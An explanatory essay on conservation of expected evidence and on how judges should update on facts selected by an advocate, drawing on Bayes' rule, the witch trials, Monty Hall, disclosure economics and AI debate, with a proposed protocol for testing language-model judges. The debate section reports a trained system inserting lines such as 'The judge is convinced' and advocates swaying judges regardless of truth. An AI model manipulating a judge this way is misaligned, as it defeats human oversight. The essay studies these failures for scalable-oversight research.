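# Conservation of expected evidence as a test of judges who are shown selected facts

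## What does conservation of expected evidence require of a judge?

Conservation of expected evidence is the result in probability theory that, for someone who reasons by the rules of probability, today's opinion equals the average of the opinions they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is. They may be quite sure that the evidence will change their opinion, but the possible changes, weighted in the same way, cancel out. The result is useful wherever one party forms an opinion from facts that another party picks, as a juror does when listening to a prosecutor. Researchers in AI safety study a similar case, in which a person or a weaker AI system hears two stronger systems argue and decides which of them is right.

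### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The judge, here, is the person or model that reads the facts and states an opinion. It considers a claim, which is either true or false, and its opinion takes the form of a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Its probability for the claim before it sees the facts is its prior; its probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a claim H and a fact E it reads

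P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where the bar means "given that". The judge takes its prior, P(H), multiplies it by how probable the fact would be if the claim were true, and divides by how probable the fact was overall. A fact that is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false therefore raises the judge's probability, and a fact that is likelier if the claim is false lowers it.

Suppose an insurer asks the judge whether somebody set a warehouse fire on purpose. The judge estimates from past fires that 40 in every 100 like this one are deliberate, so its prior is 0.40. It is about to check whether the owner raised the insurance cover in the month before the fire. Owners did so before 30 of the 40 deliberate fires and 20 of the 60 accidental ones. If this owner did, the fire belongs to a group of 50, of which 30 were deliberate, so the posterior is 30/50, or 0.60. If not, it belongs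 to the other 50, of which 10 were deliberate, so the posterior is 10/50, or 0.20. Before it opens the file, the judge can't predict which posterior it will report, but it can calculate that the two are equally likely and that their average is 0.40, the same as its prior.

### The derivation

The return to 0.40 owes nothing to the numbers in the example. Either E holds or it does not, so the probability of H splits into two parts, and the definition of conditional probability turns each part into a product:

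P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E)P(E) + P(H | not E)P(not E)

On the left of the second line stands the prior. On the right stand the two posteriors the judge might reach, each multiplied by the judge's probability of reaching it. With more than two possible observations, E₁ to Eₙ, the same argument gives

P(H) = P(H | E₁)P(E₁) + P(H | E₂)P(E₂) + … + P(H | Eₙ)P(Eₙ)

provided that exactly one of the observations must occur. The difference between the average posterior and the prior is the judge's average shift, and conservation requires it to be zero.

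The proviso matters because the list must include inconclusive outcomes. Suppose the judge in the fire case instead orders a laboratory report, and expects it to point to arson with probability 0.3, to be inconclusive with probability 0.5 and to point to an accident with probability 0.2. If the judge would put the probability of arson at 0.70 after the first result and 0.10 after the last, it must be 0.34 after an inconclusive report, since 0.21 + 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.40, the probability before the report. An inconclusive report therefore lowers the probability of arson slightly. The familiar maxim that absence of evidence is evidence of absence is a special case of conservation of expected evidence.

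The weights in these sums are the judge's own probabilities, so they reflect the judge's uncertainty about the cause of the fire. An onlooker who already knows that the fire was deliberate can predict how the judge's probability will move on average. In deliberate fires the owner has raised the cover three times in four, so the onlooker expects an average posterior of 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50, which is above the prior of 0.40. For an accidental fire the average is about 0.33, so the evidence tends to move the judge toward the truth in both cases. The judge does not know which kind of fire it was and has to average over both, which gives 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.40, the same as the prior.

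Conservation of expected evidence constrains the size of a judge's changes in confidence as well as their direction. Suppose a judge is 0.90 confident that faulty wiring started a fire, and gives a probability of 0.95 to investigators finding melted cable, which would raise its confidence to 0.94. The expected gain is 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038, and the expected loss must equal it. Since the judge gives a probability of only 0.05 to investigators finding no melted cable, that result must lower its confidence by 0.038 / 0.05 = 0.76, to 0.14. In general, if a very likely finding would raise confidence slightly, its absence must lower confidence by much more. A judge that would gain 0.04 from the cable and lose only 0.04 without it breaks the rule, even though its confidence moves in the right direction each time.

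The same trade-off explains why surprising predictions count for more in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* cites the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers observed an effect that Einstein had predicted and that surprised other physicists, as a case where confidence in a theory should rise a good deal. If a theory with a prior of 0.20 implies an observation for certain, then by Bayes' rule its probability after the observation is 0.20 divided by the probability of the observation. An observation with probability 0.80 raises the theory only to 0.25, while one with probability 0.25 raises it to 0.80. A failed prediction reduces the theory's probability to zero in both cases, so the prediction that was more likely to fail must raise it more when it succeeds.

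### Spee and the witch trials

Yudkowsky (2007) named the principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrated it with the German witch trials of the seventeenth century. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, attacked the trials in his 1631 book *Cautio Criminalis*. *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, a translated selection from the book, follows a woman Spee calls Gaia through the procedure. The judges count an immoral life as strong evidence against her, and a virtuous life as equally strong evidence, since they believe witches try to appear especially virtuous. They take fear in prison as a sign of a guilty conscience, and calm as the usual boasting of witches. If she refutes the charges, they hold her eloquence against her. When people hear that they have been denounced, fleeing counts as a sign of guilt, and staying as a sign that the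 devil is holding them in place.

Some of these inferences are reasonable on their own, since a real witch, if there were any, might well pretend to be virtuous. The error is in treating both a fact and its opposite as evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose a court starts at 0.30 and would go to 0.40 on learning of a virtuous life and to 0.50 on learning of an immoral one. Whatever probabilities it gives the two lives, its average posterior will be between 0.40 and 0.50, when it should equal the starting 0.30. Yudkowsky points out that if a virtuous life is evidence that a woman is a witch, then an immoral life must be evidence that she is not. He applies the same reasoning to the wartime argument that the absence of sabotage proved the existence of a Japanese-American fifth column. Anyone who made that argument would have had to treat actual sabotage as evidence against a fifth column.

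A person who attends one trial cannot see the fault, because the accused in that trial has led only one of the two lives. Spee was unusual because, as a confessor, he met many of the accused and could compare what the judges made of opposite behaviour. Anyone who wants to check a judge for the same fault similarly needs to know how the judge would have responded to the evidence that did not turn up, as well as how the judge responded to the evidence that did.

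Even a court that does not mind being unfair has a reason to care about conservation of expected evidence, because violating it can lose the court money on bets. When the court's probability that Gaia is a witch is 0.30, it should consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if she is one, and so be willing to sell the ticket. After looking into her life, whichever life she led, it values the ticket at 40 cents or more and should be willing to buy it back at that price, losing at least ten cents. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses arguments of this type, called Dutch book arguments, which show that a set of opinions is defective by describing bets that a person with those opinions should accept but that together guarantee a loss.

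The other answer concerns accuracy. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013), a post on a blog for mathematical philosophy, sets out a version of it. If every opinion the court might come to hold is higher than its present one, then some higher number is closer to all of them, and the court has no good reason to wait before adopting it. In the post, the requirement applies to a prior and an updating rule together, so the court can either start with a higher probability of Gaia's guilt or change how her virtue affects its opinion.

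A court that was certain of guilt from the start, with a prior of 1, would stay at 1 whatever it learned. Its average shift would be zero, so it would satisfy conservation of expected evidence even though its mind was closed. Spee's judges violate the principle because they claimed to be finding new evidence at every step.

### Other names, and the reflection principle

Mathematicians call this result the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists both names. For any uncertain quantity, the average of the estimates one might make after learning something equals the estimate one makes now. The version for judges follows if the quantity is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false.

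Research on language models usually uses a third name, the martingale property. A martingale is a sequence of uncertain numbers in which the expected next value, given everything so far, is the present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. *Martingale Score* (2025) writes the property as E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0 for every p, where Δb is the change in belief and p is the prior. This means that knowing a judge's prior should not help predict which way the judge will move on average. A judge fails if it tends to move up when it starts high and down when it starts low, and the paper uses that tendency as its measure of entrenched belief.

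Philosophers arrived at a similar requirement through the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, if I suppose that tomorrow I will give a claim probability r, then on that supposition I should give it r now. Briggs describes a person who obeys the principle as treating their future self as an expert, and shows that such a person's present probability equals their expected future probability, which looks like conservation of expected evidence. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, makes the connection exact for people who are certain that they will keep updating rationally. Their successive probabilities form a martingale, and reflection is a special case of that fact.

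For everyone else, conservation and reflection are different requirements. Conservation follows from the axioms of probability and concerns the posteriors that Bayes' rule would produce, while reflection concerns whatever opinion a person will in fact hold, however they come by it. It is therefore easy to find cases where obeying reflection would be foolish, and Briggs collects six kinds. In one, due to David Christensen, a person is about to take a drug that makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. To obey reflection, they would have to be 99 per cent sure already. In another, due to Patrick Maher, a person thinks it 90 per cent likely that a magician named Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and also knows that Persi is eloquent enough to convince them completely that he does. They would be wrong to treat their own future certainty that the coin landed heads as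 proof that it did.

Briggs concludes that a person should obey reflection only if they are certain they will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence, and should come close to obeying it if they are nearly certain. Someone who violates it because they lack that confidence has what Briggs calls self-doubt, which is a lesser fault than incoherence and is often just realistic. So a judge about to hear a gifted persuader can be right to distrust the opinion it will hold afterward. If the judge's confidence then rises because of the persuader's eloquence, the error is in that update, not in the earlier distrust.

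### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, two AI systems try to persuade a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems whose work is too complicated to check directly. Each system states an answer to a question, then the two take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides who won. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a motive to expose the other's mistakes, and the proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Some questions involve material too large for the judge to take in, such as an enormous photograph or the whole internet, so the debaters may reveal small pieces of it. Irving and colleagues insist that these pieces be genuine, because no one can usefully argue over a coin toss if nobody ever shows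 the coin. They tried an extreme form in which debaters revealed single pixels of an image. Debaters under this rule can't falsify the pieces they reveal, but they still choose which ones the judge sees.

Debate has since been tested in experiments, with mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges picked the correct statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. They showed no such gain with a lone advocate, a single system that argues for one answer without an opponent. In the same study, some AI judges improved, while others did not or even became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a lone advocate on programming and logic problems and found that the lone advocate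 made judges more likely to endorse its answer whether or not the answer was correct. Training can make this problem worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a system that learned to argue alone before a weakened judge began inserting remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

A rule that confined debaters to true facts would end tricks of that last sort, but debaters would still choose which facts to show. Suppose a debater in the warehouse case has the case file and wants a verdict of arson. If the owner raised the insurance cover, the debater shows that. If not, the file may contain a debt, a quarrel with a business partner, or a back door left unlocked. The judge gave even odds to the raised cover, because half of all such fires have it, but a motivated reader of a thick file should be nearly certain to find something incriminating. If each such fact raises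 the judge's probability of arson as much as it would have if a random check had turned it up, the judge can foresee that rise before the debater opens the file, much as Spee could foresee the verdict on Gaia. The formula needs a probability for each observation. Should that be the probability that the fact is true, or the probability that this debater would choose to show it?

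## Over which ways of choosing the facts must the average be taken?

The formula must use the probability that the debater will show the fact, because a fact in the case file does not affect the judge until someone shows it. That probability depends on the fact pool, which is the set of true facts the debater could show, and on the selection rule, which is the procedure that determines which of them the judge sees. For example, a clerk might pull out a page at random, while a debater might look for the most damaging page. The same judge can satisfy conservation of expected evidence under the first rule and violate it under the second, as a small example shows.

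### One fact out of three

Suppose the judge's prior for a claim is 1/2 and the pool holds three facts, each either favourable or unfavourable to the claim. Each fact is favourable with probability 2/3 if the claim is true and 1/3 if it is false. The facts are independent given whether the claim is true. The judge knows all this and will see one fact.

If someone draws the fact at random, it is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable. By Bayes' rule a favourable fact raises the judge's probability to 2/3 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 1/3. The average is 1/2, the same as the prior.

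Now let a lone advocate for the claim choose. It shows a favourable fact whenever the pool contains one, picking at random if there are several. It fails only when all three facts are unfavourable, which has probability (1/3)³ = 1/27 if the claim is true and (2/3)³ = 8/27 if it is false, or 1/6 overall. The judge therefore sees a favourable fact with probability 5/6. A naive judge treats each fact it sees as if someone had drawn it without regard to what it says, so it still moves to 2/3 or to 1/3, and its average posterior is

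5/6 × 2/3 + 1/6 × 1/3 = 11/18 ≈ 0.61

which is an average shift of +0.11. The advocate has told no lies, and the naive judge has made no slip in its arithmetic, which would be correct for a random draw. The harm is greatest when the claim is false. Random facts would then bring the judge's probability down to 0.44 on average, while the advocate's choices raise it to 0.57.

A selection-aware judge updates on the event that this advocate chose to show this fact. The advocate finds something favourable to show with probability 26/27 if the claim is true and 19/27 if it is false, so a favourable fact raises the judge only to 26/45, or about 0.58. An unfavourable fact is much more informative than before, because the advocate shows one only when it has nothing better, and it lowers the judge to 1/9. The average posterior is

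5/6 × 26/45 + 1/6 × 1/9 = 1/2

and conservation holds again. As with the melted cable, a likely small gain balances an unlikely large loss.

The selection-aware judge does well here because it assumes the right selection rule. Suppose it still assumes that an advocate chose the fact, but the fact was drawn at random. It now sees an unfavourable fact half the time, and each time takes this as a sign that the whole pool is unfavourable. Its average posterior falls to ½ × 26/45 + ½ × 1/9 = 31/90, or about 0.34. The average shift is about −0.16, a larger error than the naive judge made with the advocate.

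A judge might also be unsure which rule is in use. If it gives each of the two rules a probability of 1/2, a favourable fact raises its posterior to 11/18 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 5/18. Its average posterior is then 5/9 when the advocate chooses and 4/9 when the draw is random. The average shift from the prior of 1/2 is therefore non-zero under either rule alone, but zero when averaged over both rules.

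| What the judge expects | Average posterior when the fact is random | Average posterior when the advocate chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A random fact (naive judge) | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| The advocate's choice (selection-aware judge) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Every judge in the table conserves expected evidence under its own beliefs about how the facts are selected. The naive judge expects favourable facts half the time, and if it were right about that, its posteriors would average 1/2. The average is 0.61 only when someone who knows how the advocate chooses calculates it with the true frequencies. Probability theory guarantees a zero average shift only when the average is taken over the selection rules the judge thinks possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. For the guarantee to hold in practice, the judge's beliefs about selection must also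 be correct.

### Updating on being shown the fact

The naive judge's mistake is the one that makes the Monty Hall puzzle hard. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Many people reason that each of the two remaining doors now has a 1/2 probability of hiding the car. But they would say so whichever door the host opened, so they could have known beforehand that their probability for the door they picked would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

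Conservation of expected evidence is enough to solve the Monty Hall puzzle. Suppose the host always opens a door with a goat behind it, never opens the contestant's door, and chooses at random when both other doors hide goats. The two doors he might open are then symmetrical, so the contestant's probability that the car is behind the original door must be the same whichever one he opens. The two posteriors must average to the prior of 1/3, so each is 1/3. The remaining door has a probability of 2/3, and the contestant should switch.

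In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern discuss this puzzle alongside an older one about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. Naive updating lowers *a*'s chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears, so he could have made the same update without asking. What he should conclude depends on how the jailer chooses the name. If the jailer avoids naming *c* whenever he truthfully can, then hearing him name *c* tells *a* that *b* will live and that he himself will die.

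Grünwald and Halpern trace the error to the set of possibilities over which people update. In what they call the naive space, each possibility specifies only the state of the world, such as where the car is. In the sophisticated space, each possibility also includes what the host or the jailer would do in that state. Updating by Bayes' rule in the sophisticated space gives the right answer to both puzzles.

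Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, shows that the same true report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. His example is a coin biased two to one, equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had chosen those three flips in advance and would have reported them however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. Yudkowsky advises considering all the situations in which a speaker following this rule would have said this sentence, rather than all those in which the sentence is true.

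He treats the Monty Hall host in the same way. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, and happens to reveal no prize, the other two doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the winning one, a contestant who sees a door opened can be certain that staying wins.

Statisticians have a condition for when naive updating is safe, called coarsening at random. The name comes from a picture in which the world first settles into some detailed state, and then some process turns that state into a coarser report, such as "the fourth flip was heads". Naive updating on a report is correct if the process was equally likely to produce that report in every possible state in which it is true. In symbols, Grünwald and Halpern's condition is that

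P(report U | state w) = P(report U | state w′)

for any two possible states w and w′ in which U is true.

A random draw from the three-fact pool meets the condition, because the judge sees a favourable fact 1 with probability 1/3 whatever the other two facts are like. The advocate's choice fails the condition, because the advocate shows a favourable fact 1 with probability 1/3 if the other two are also favourable, 1/2 if only one of them is, and 1 if neither is. The advocate is therefore most likely to show this fact when the other two are unfavourable, which is why a selection-aware judge reaches only 26/45 instead of 2/3.

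Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only when no two of the possible reports can be true together. The judge in the warehouse case met this requirement when it checked for itself whether the owner had raised the insurance cover, since the answer had to be yes or no. The condition also holds if someone chooses a question without regard to the facts and then reports the answer, whatever it is. It usually fails when reports overlap. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives the example of a person who is told either that a die landed in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it landed in {3, 4, 5, 6}. With a fair die, naive updating raises the probability of a 3 or a 4 from 1/3 to 1/2 on either report, and no way of choosing between the reports can make both updates correct. Reports drawn from a case file often overlap in this way, because many facts in the file are true at once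 and the debater picks among them.

A judge can't find out whether selection is harmless by studying only what it sees. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof that the frequencies of the reports alone can never rule out coarsening at random. They illustrate the problem with a drug trial in which some patients drop out. The researchers know how many left and how the drug affected those who stayed, but they can't infer from this how it would have affected the others. They must either assume that the two groups respond alike or get information from outside the trial. Similarly, anyone who wants to know how a debater's choices distort a judge's view has to look at the facts the debater left out.

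Being selection-aware is also hard in practice. Even the prisoners' puzzle leaves out how often the jailer names *b* when both *b* and *c* will die. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes update rules for people who don't know the selection rule. Grünwald and Halpern mention the cruder option of ignoring the new information, which they say often works better than naive updating.

In this example, whether the naive judge does worse than a judge that ignores the advocate depends on the size of the pool. Each judge's score is the average squared distance between its probability and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. A judge that ignores the advocate stays at 1/2 and scores 0.25. With three facts in the pool, the naive judge does slightly better, at about 0.23. With ten, the advocate finds a favourable fact 99 per cent of the time, and the naive judge's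 score worsens to about 0.27. A selection-aware judge shown a favourable fact from that pool would move only from 0.50 to 0.504.

This is a reason to discount selected facts, but Yudkowsky warns against using it to dismiss every unwelcome argument. If a person already knows a subject well, an opponent's one-sided case gives them little reason to suspect that there are facts that favour their side they haven't heard, and the awkward facts the opponent mentions still count.

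### What silence tells the judge

So far the advocate has had to show exactly one fact. Suppose instead that it may show any number of the three, and that it shows all the favourable ones and no others. A selection-aware judge learns the whole pool, since it can count each missing fact as unfavourable. Its posterior is 8/9 after three favourable facts, 2/3 after two, 1/3 after one and 1/9 after none, and these posteriors average 1/2. A naive judge that updates on the facts it sees and ignores the missing ones averages 0.72, twice the shift from 1/2 that the advocate achieved with a single fact.

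A single favourable fact therefore lowers the selection-aware judge's probability from 1/2 to 1/3, because an advocate with a good case would have shown more. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an essay on Gwern.net, offers this as a possible explanation of the backfire effect, in which people who hear arguments against a belief come to hold it more strongly, perhaps because they expected better arguments.

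If the advocate shows its facts one at a time, the judge's probability rises with each fact and falls sharply when the advocate stops. Before the advocate begins, the probability is 1/2. The first favourable fact raises it to 0.58, since the judge now knows that the pool contains at least one. A second would raise it to 0.74 and a third to 0.89, but if the advocate stops after the first, it drops to 1/3. Yudkowsky describes the same pattern for a "clever arguer" in a comment under his post. Conservation of expected evidence still holds because the advocate might stop at each stage, although another commenter objected that a probability that rises with every point seems to violate it. After the first fact there is a 60 per cent chance of a second and a 40 per cent chance of the advocate stopping, so the expected probability is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.58, the same as the judge's current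 probability.

In 1981, two economists studying sellers who know more than their customers explained why an advocate would show every favourable fact to a judge who draws such conclusions. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asks whether a law that forces sellers to disclose information adds anything to a law against lying. He imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes that hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may put any true statement on the label, such as "at least three apples", or leave it blank.

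Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, and buyers at first pay for 50 apples when a box has no label. Sellers with more than 50 would then do better to print the number. The boxes still unlabelled would hold between 0 and 50 apples, 25 on average, so buyers would pay for only 25, and sellers with more than 25 would start to label their boxes too. This repeats until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The same reasoning applies to vague labels. Buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven". Economists call this unraveling, and it ends in full disclosure even though no law requires it.

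In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) uses conservation of expected evidence to prove the same result. In his model, a salesman has several measurements of a product's quality and can report them as precisely or as vaguely as he likes, so long as the report is true. The buyer understands the salesman's motives and buys more the higher the quality seems. Since the salesman could always report everything, he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high. The buyer's estimate after the report is therefore never below the estimate that the full data would support. But both estimates, averaged over all the data the salesman might have, must equal the buyer's prior estimate. Since the first estimate is never below the second and their averages are the same, the two are always equal, and the salesman can't gain by hiding anything.

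Unraveling depends on several assumptions. False statements must be impossible, or at least easy to expose and punish. Reporting and checking must cost next to nothing. The buyer must know which way the seller wants to sway them and that the seller has the information. Milgrom points out that his proof in effect assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

In practice, the difficulty of communicating facts is an obvious obstacle to full disclosure. Grossman's example is a doctor who could prove the value of his work on ulcers to a patient only by giving the patient about four years of medical training. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of the salesman's measurements. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. The case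 in which the advocate shows one fact out of three is a simple version of this, with two grades of fact. The judge never learns the other facts, but if it allows for how the advocate chose, its average shift is still zero.

Unraveling also stops when the buyer is unsure what the seller knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and stays silent about a bad one, so the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result or has no result to report. Suppose the product is equally likely to be good or bad and the test is inconclusive half the time. A silent seller's product is then good with probability 1/3. This helps sellers who are hiding a bad result, since the buyer would otherwise put that probability at 0, and hurts sellers with no result to report, whose products are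 good half the time. The buyer's average posterior is still 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, equal to the prior, so conservation of expected evidence holds even though some information stays hidden.

Finally, the buyer has to draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) read the experiments on this as evidence that people are too trusting, though not completely naive. Some theoretical work on debate assumes a naive judge. For example, the judge in Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) updates only on the revealed facts.

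*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, suggests using Milgrom's model to study what AI systems will choose to reveal, and lists its implications for debate as an open problem. A judge in a debate is likely to resemble the buyer who doesn't know whether the test gave a result. When a debater has searched more material than the judge can read, the judge can't tell whether the debater hid a missing fact, the debater never found it, or it doesn't exist.

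## How can the test be run by varying which true facts are revealed?

An experimenter who has assembled a case file knows every fact in it, including those the judge never sees. By showing the same judge different selections from the file, the experimenter can measure how a debater's choice of facts changes the judge's opinion. No published study appears to have run the whole test on debate judges, but researchers have run parts of it on language models that forecast events or reason from records. Their methods supply most of what a full study would need.

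### The procedure

1. Collect cases with known answers. For each, write down the claim, a short neutral description of the case, and a fact pool of perhaps ten true facts.
2. Give the judge only the description and ask how probable the claim is. The answer is the prior.
3. Choose facts from the pool under several selection rules: a random draw, a lone advocate for the claim, a lone advocate against it, and two opposed debaters who each pick some of the facts.
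4. Show each selection to the judge in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation in which it can't see its earlier answers, and ask the same question again. The answer is a posterior.
5. For each rule, subtract the prior from the posterior in every case and average the differences. The result is the average shift under that rule.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, this time telling the judge which rule is in use.

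A judge that doesn't know the rule has to guess it and may be wrong. Once the judge knows the rule, its average shift should be zero under each rule separately. It also needs to know the size of the pool, since a favourable fact that an advocate picked from ten is much weaker evidence than one picked from three.

A judge that isn't told the rule reads the same text whether a clerk or an advocate picked the fact. The same set of posteriors can therefore be used for every rule, and only the weights change. If the judge is told the rule, each rule requires its own set of posteriors.

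The simplest advocate follows a fixed rule. The experimenter shows the judge each fact alone, and the advocate uses the fact that produced the highest posterior. The judge then has to read that fact again in another fresh context. Its answers vary between readings, so the highest of ten is usually too high, and that error alone would look like an average shift. A language model instructed to argue for the claim is a more realistic advocate, but its selection rule is harder to describe, so the experimenter can tell the judge the advocate's goal but not exactly how it chooses facts.

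Every average shift needs a standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance from one set of cases to another. It equals the standard deviation of the case-by-case shifts divided by the square root of the number of cases. When a lone advocate selects one fact out of three, the naive judge rises by 1/6 in five cases out of six and falls by 1/6 in the other, so the shifts have a standard deviation of about 0.12. With 100 cases, the standard error is 0.012, and the average shift of 0.11 is nine standard errors from zero. At the same standard deviation, an average shift of 0.01 would need about 600 cases to be two standard errors from zero. These counts refer to separate cases. If the judge sees ten selections from one file, the ten posteriors are all affected by that file's peculiarities, so the experimenter should first average them into a single shift for the case.

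A judge that remembers the answer can ignore the facts it is shown. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, avoided this by testing models on events that happened after their training data ended. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, took some of his claims from an existing collection and had a language model replace every name in them with an invented one. The facts must also affect the correct probability. Paleka and colleagues had a language model score 2,000 possible pairs of questions for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check, to avoid pairing unrelated questions such as the value of SpaceX and the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A judge that is rightly near certainty would also pass trivially. Potash kept only items whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9 and depended appreciably on the missing piece of information.

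Asking for the prior and posterior in one conversation rather than in separate ones can change the result. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three language models for the probabilities of related events. When they put each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 10 per cent. A model that can see its earlier answers can fit the next one to them, and a judge that has just written "0.40" may keep its posterior close to that number for the same reason. A debate judge doesn't normally write down a prior, so fresh contexts are closer to ordinary use. With human judges, a fresh context means a different person for each answer.

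*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a single stated probability with a belief inferred from a model's many other answers about the same case. For the best models, the single answer has over 90 per cent of the inferred belief's power to predict what else the model will say and do, but for weak models it has much less. Debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters, so a study should ask such judges for their probability several times.

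### Why one case is not enough

Imagine a real case that fits the three-fact example, with a prior of 1/2, in which two of the three facts happen to be favourable. If the experimenter draws one fact at random, and does so many times, a perfect Bayesian sees a favourable fact on two draws out of three. Its average posterior is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

which is an average shift of about +0.06. Yet the judge has made no mistake, and nobody has picked facts to sway it.

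The prior of 1/2 was an average over all the pools the judge might have faced. A pool has three favourable facts with probability 1/6, two with probability 1/3, one with probability 1/3 and none with probability 1/6. Random draws from these pools give average posteriors of 2/3, 5/9, 4/9 and 1/3, and the weighted average of these posteriors is 1/2. An experimenter who keeps drawing from a single pool with two favourable facts will estimate 5/9 more precisely, but the average won't move closer to 1/2.

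True facts tend to point towards the truth, so a large collection of cases has the same problem if it contains too many true claims or too many false ones. Let p be the judge's prior and q the share of claims in the collection that are true. Let T be the judge's average posterior when the claim is true, and F its average posterior when the claim is false. Conservation requires that pT + (1 − p)F = p, but what the experimenter observes is qT + (1 − q)F. Subtracting one from the other gives

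average shift = (q − p)(T − F)

For random draws in the three-fact example, T is 5/9 and F is 4/9. If 70 per cent of the claims are true and the judge starts at 0.50, the average shift is 0.2 × 1/9, or about 0.02. If the judge saw facts that settled every case, T would be 1 and F would be 0, and the average shift would be 0.20. Better evidence therefore makes the spurious shift larger. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) describe the general tendency of someone who updates correctly from a wrong prior to move, on average, towards the right one.

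### Getting the weights right

The experimenter can match the cases to the judge, so that 30 per cent of the claims to which the judge gives a prior of 0.3 are true, and likewise at every other level. Telling the judge how often claims of this kind are true helps. If the collection still doesn't match, the experimenter can average the posteriors for true and false claims separately, then combine the two averages with weights p and 1 − p. The facts must also appear as often as the judge expects, which is harder to arrange. People who compile case files tend to keep the striking facts and drop the dull ones, which can shift the posteriors of a judge that expects an ordinary file.

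Matching takes many cases with known answers, and one can always suspect that a non-zero shift reflects the collection rather than the judge. The random draw is a useful control. In the collection where 70 per cent of the claims are true, the naive judge's average shift is 0.02 with random facts and 0.13 with the advocate's. The difference of 0.11 is, to two decimal places, the shift that a matched collection would have given.

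The experimenter can also invent the cases and so know every probability. In one of Potash's items, which asks whether a textile plant will close, such claims are true 30 per cent of the time, careful sources are right 85 per cent of the time and careless ones 55 per cent, and 65 per cent of sources are careful. The text also gives the past record of some of the sources and what each one now reports. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.307. Filbry and colleagues built a more elaborate environment, ProteinWorld. Each of its worlds has its own fictional protein classes and random probabilities linking them to measurements, so it cannot have appeared in any model's training data. An experimenter could generate thousands of case files in the same way, apply any selection rule to them, and calculate the posterior a perfect judge would reach under that rule. The experimenter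 could then compare a judge's answers with the correct ones in each case as well as on average.

Invented cases can end up testing only arithmetic. All seven models in Potash's study were almost exactly consistent on the synthetic items that stated every number, but most were less consistent when the text used words such as "usually". A judge might therefore pass the test when given numbers but still fail it when given a debater's prose. Stating the facts in words makes the task more like a debate, but the experimenter then doesn't know what probability the judge attaches to each word.

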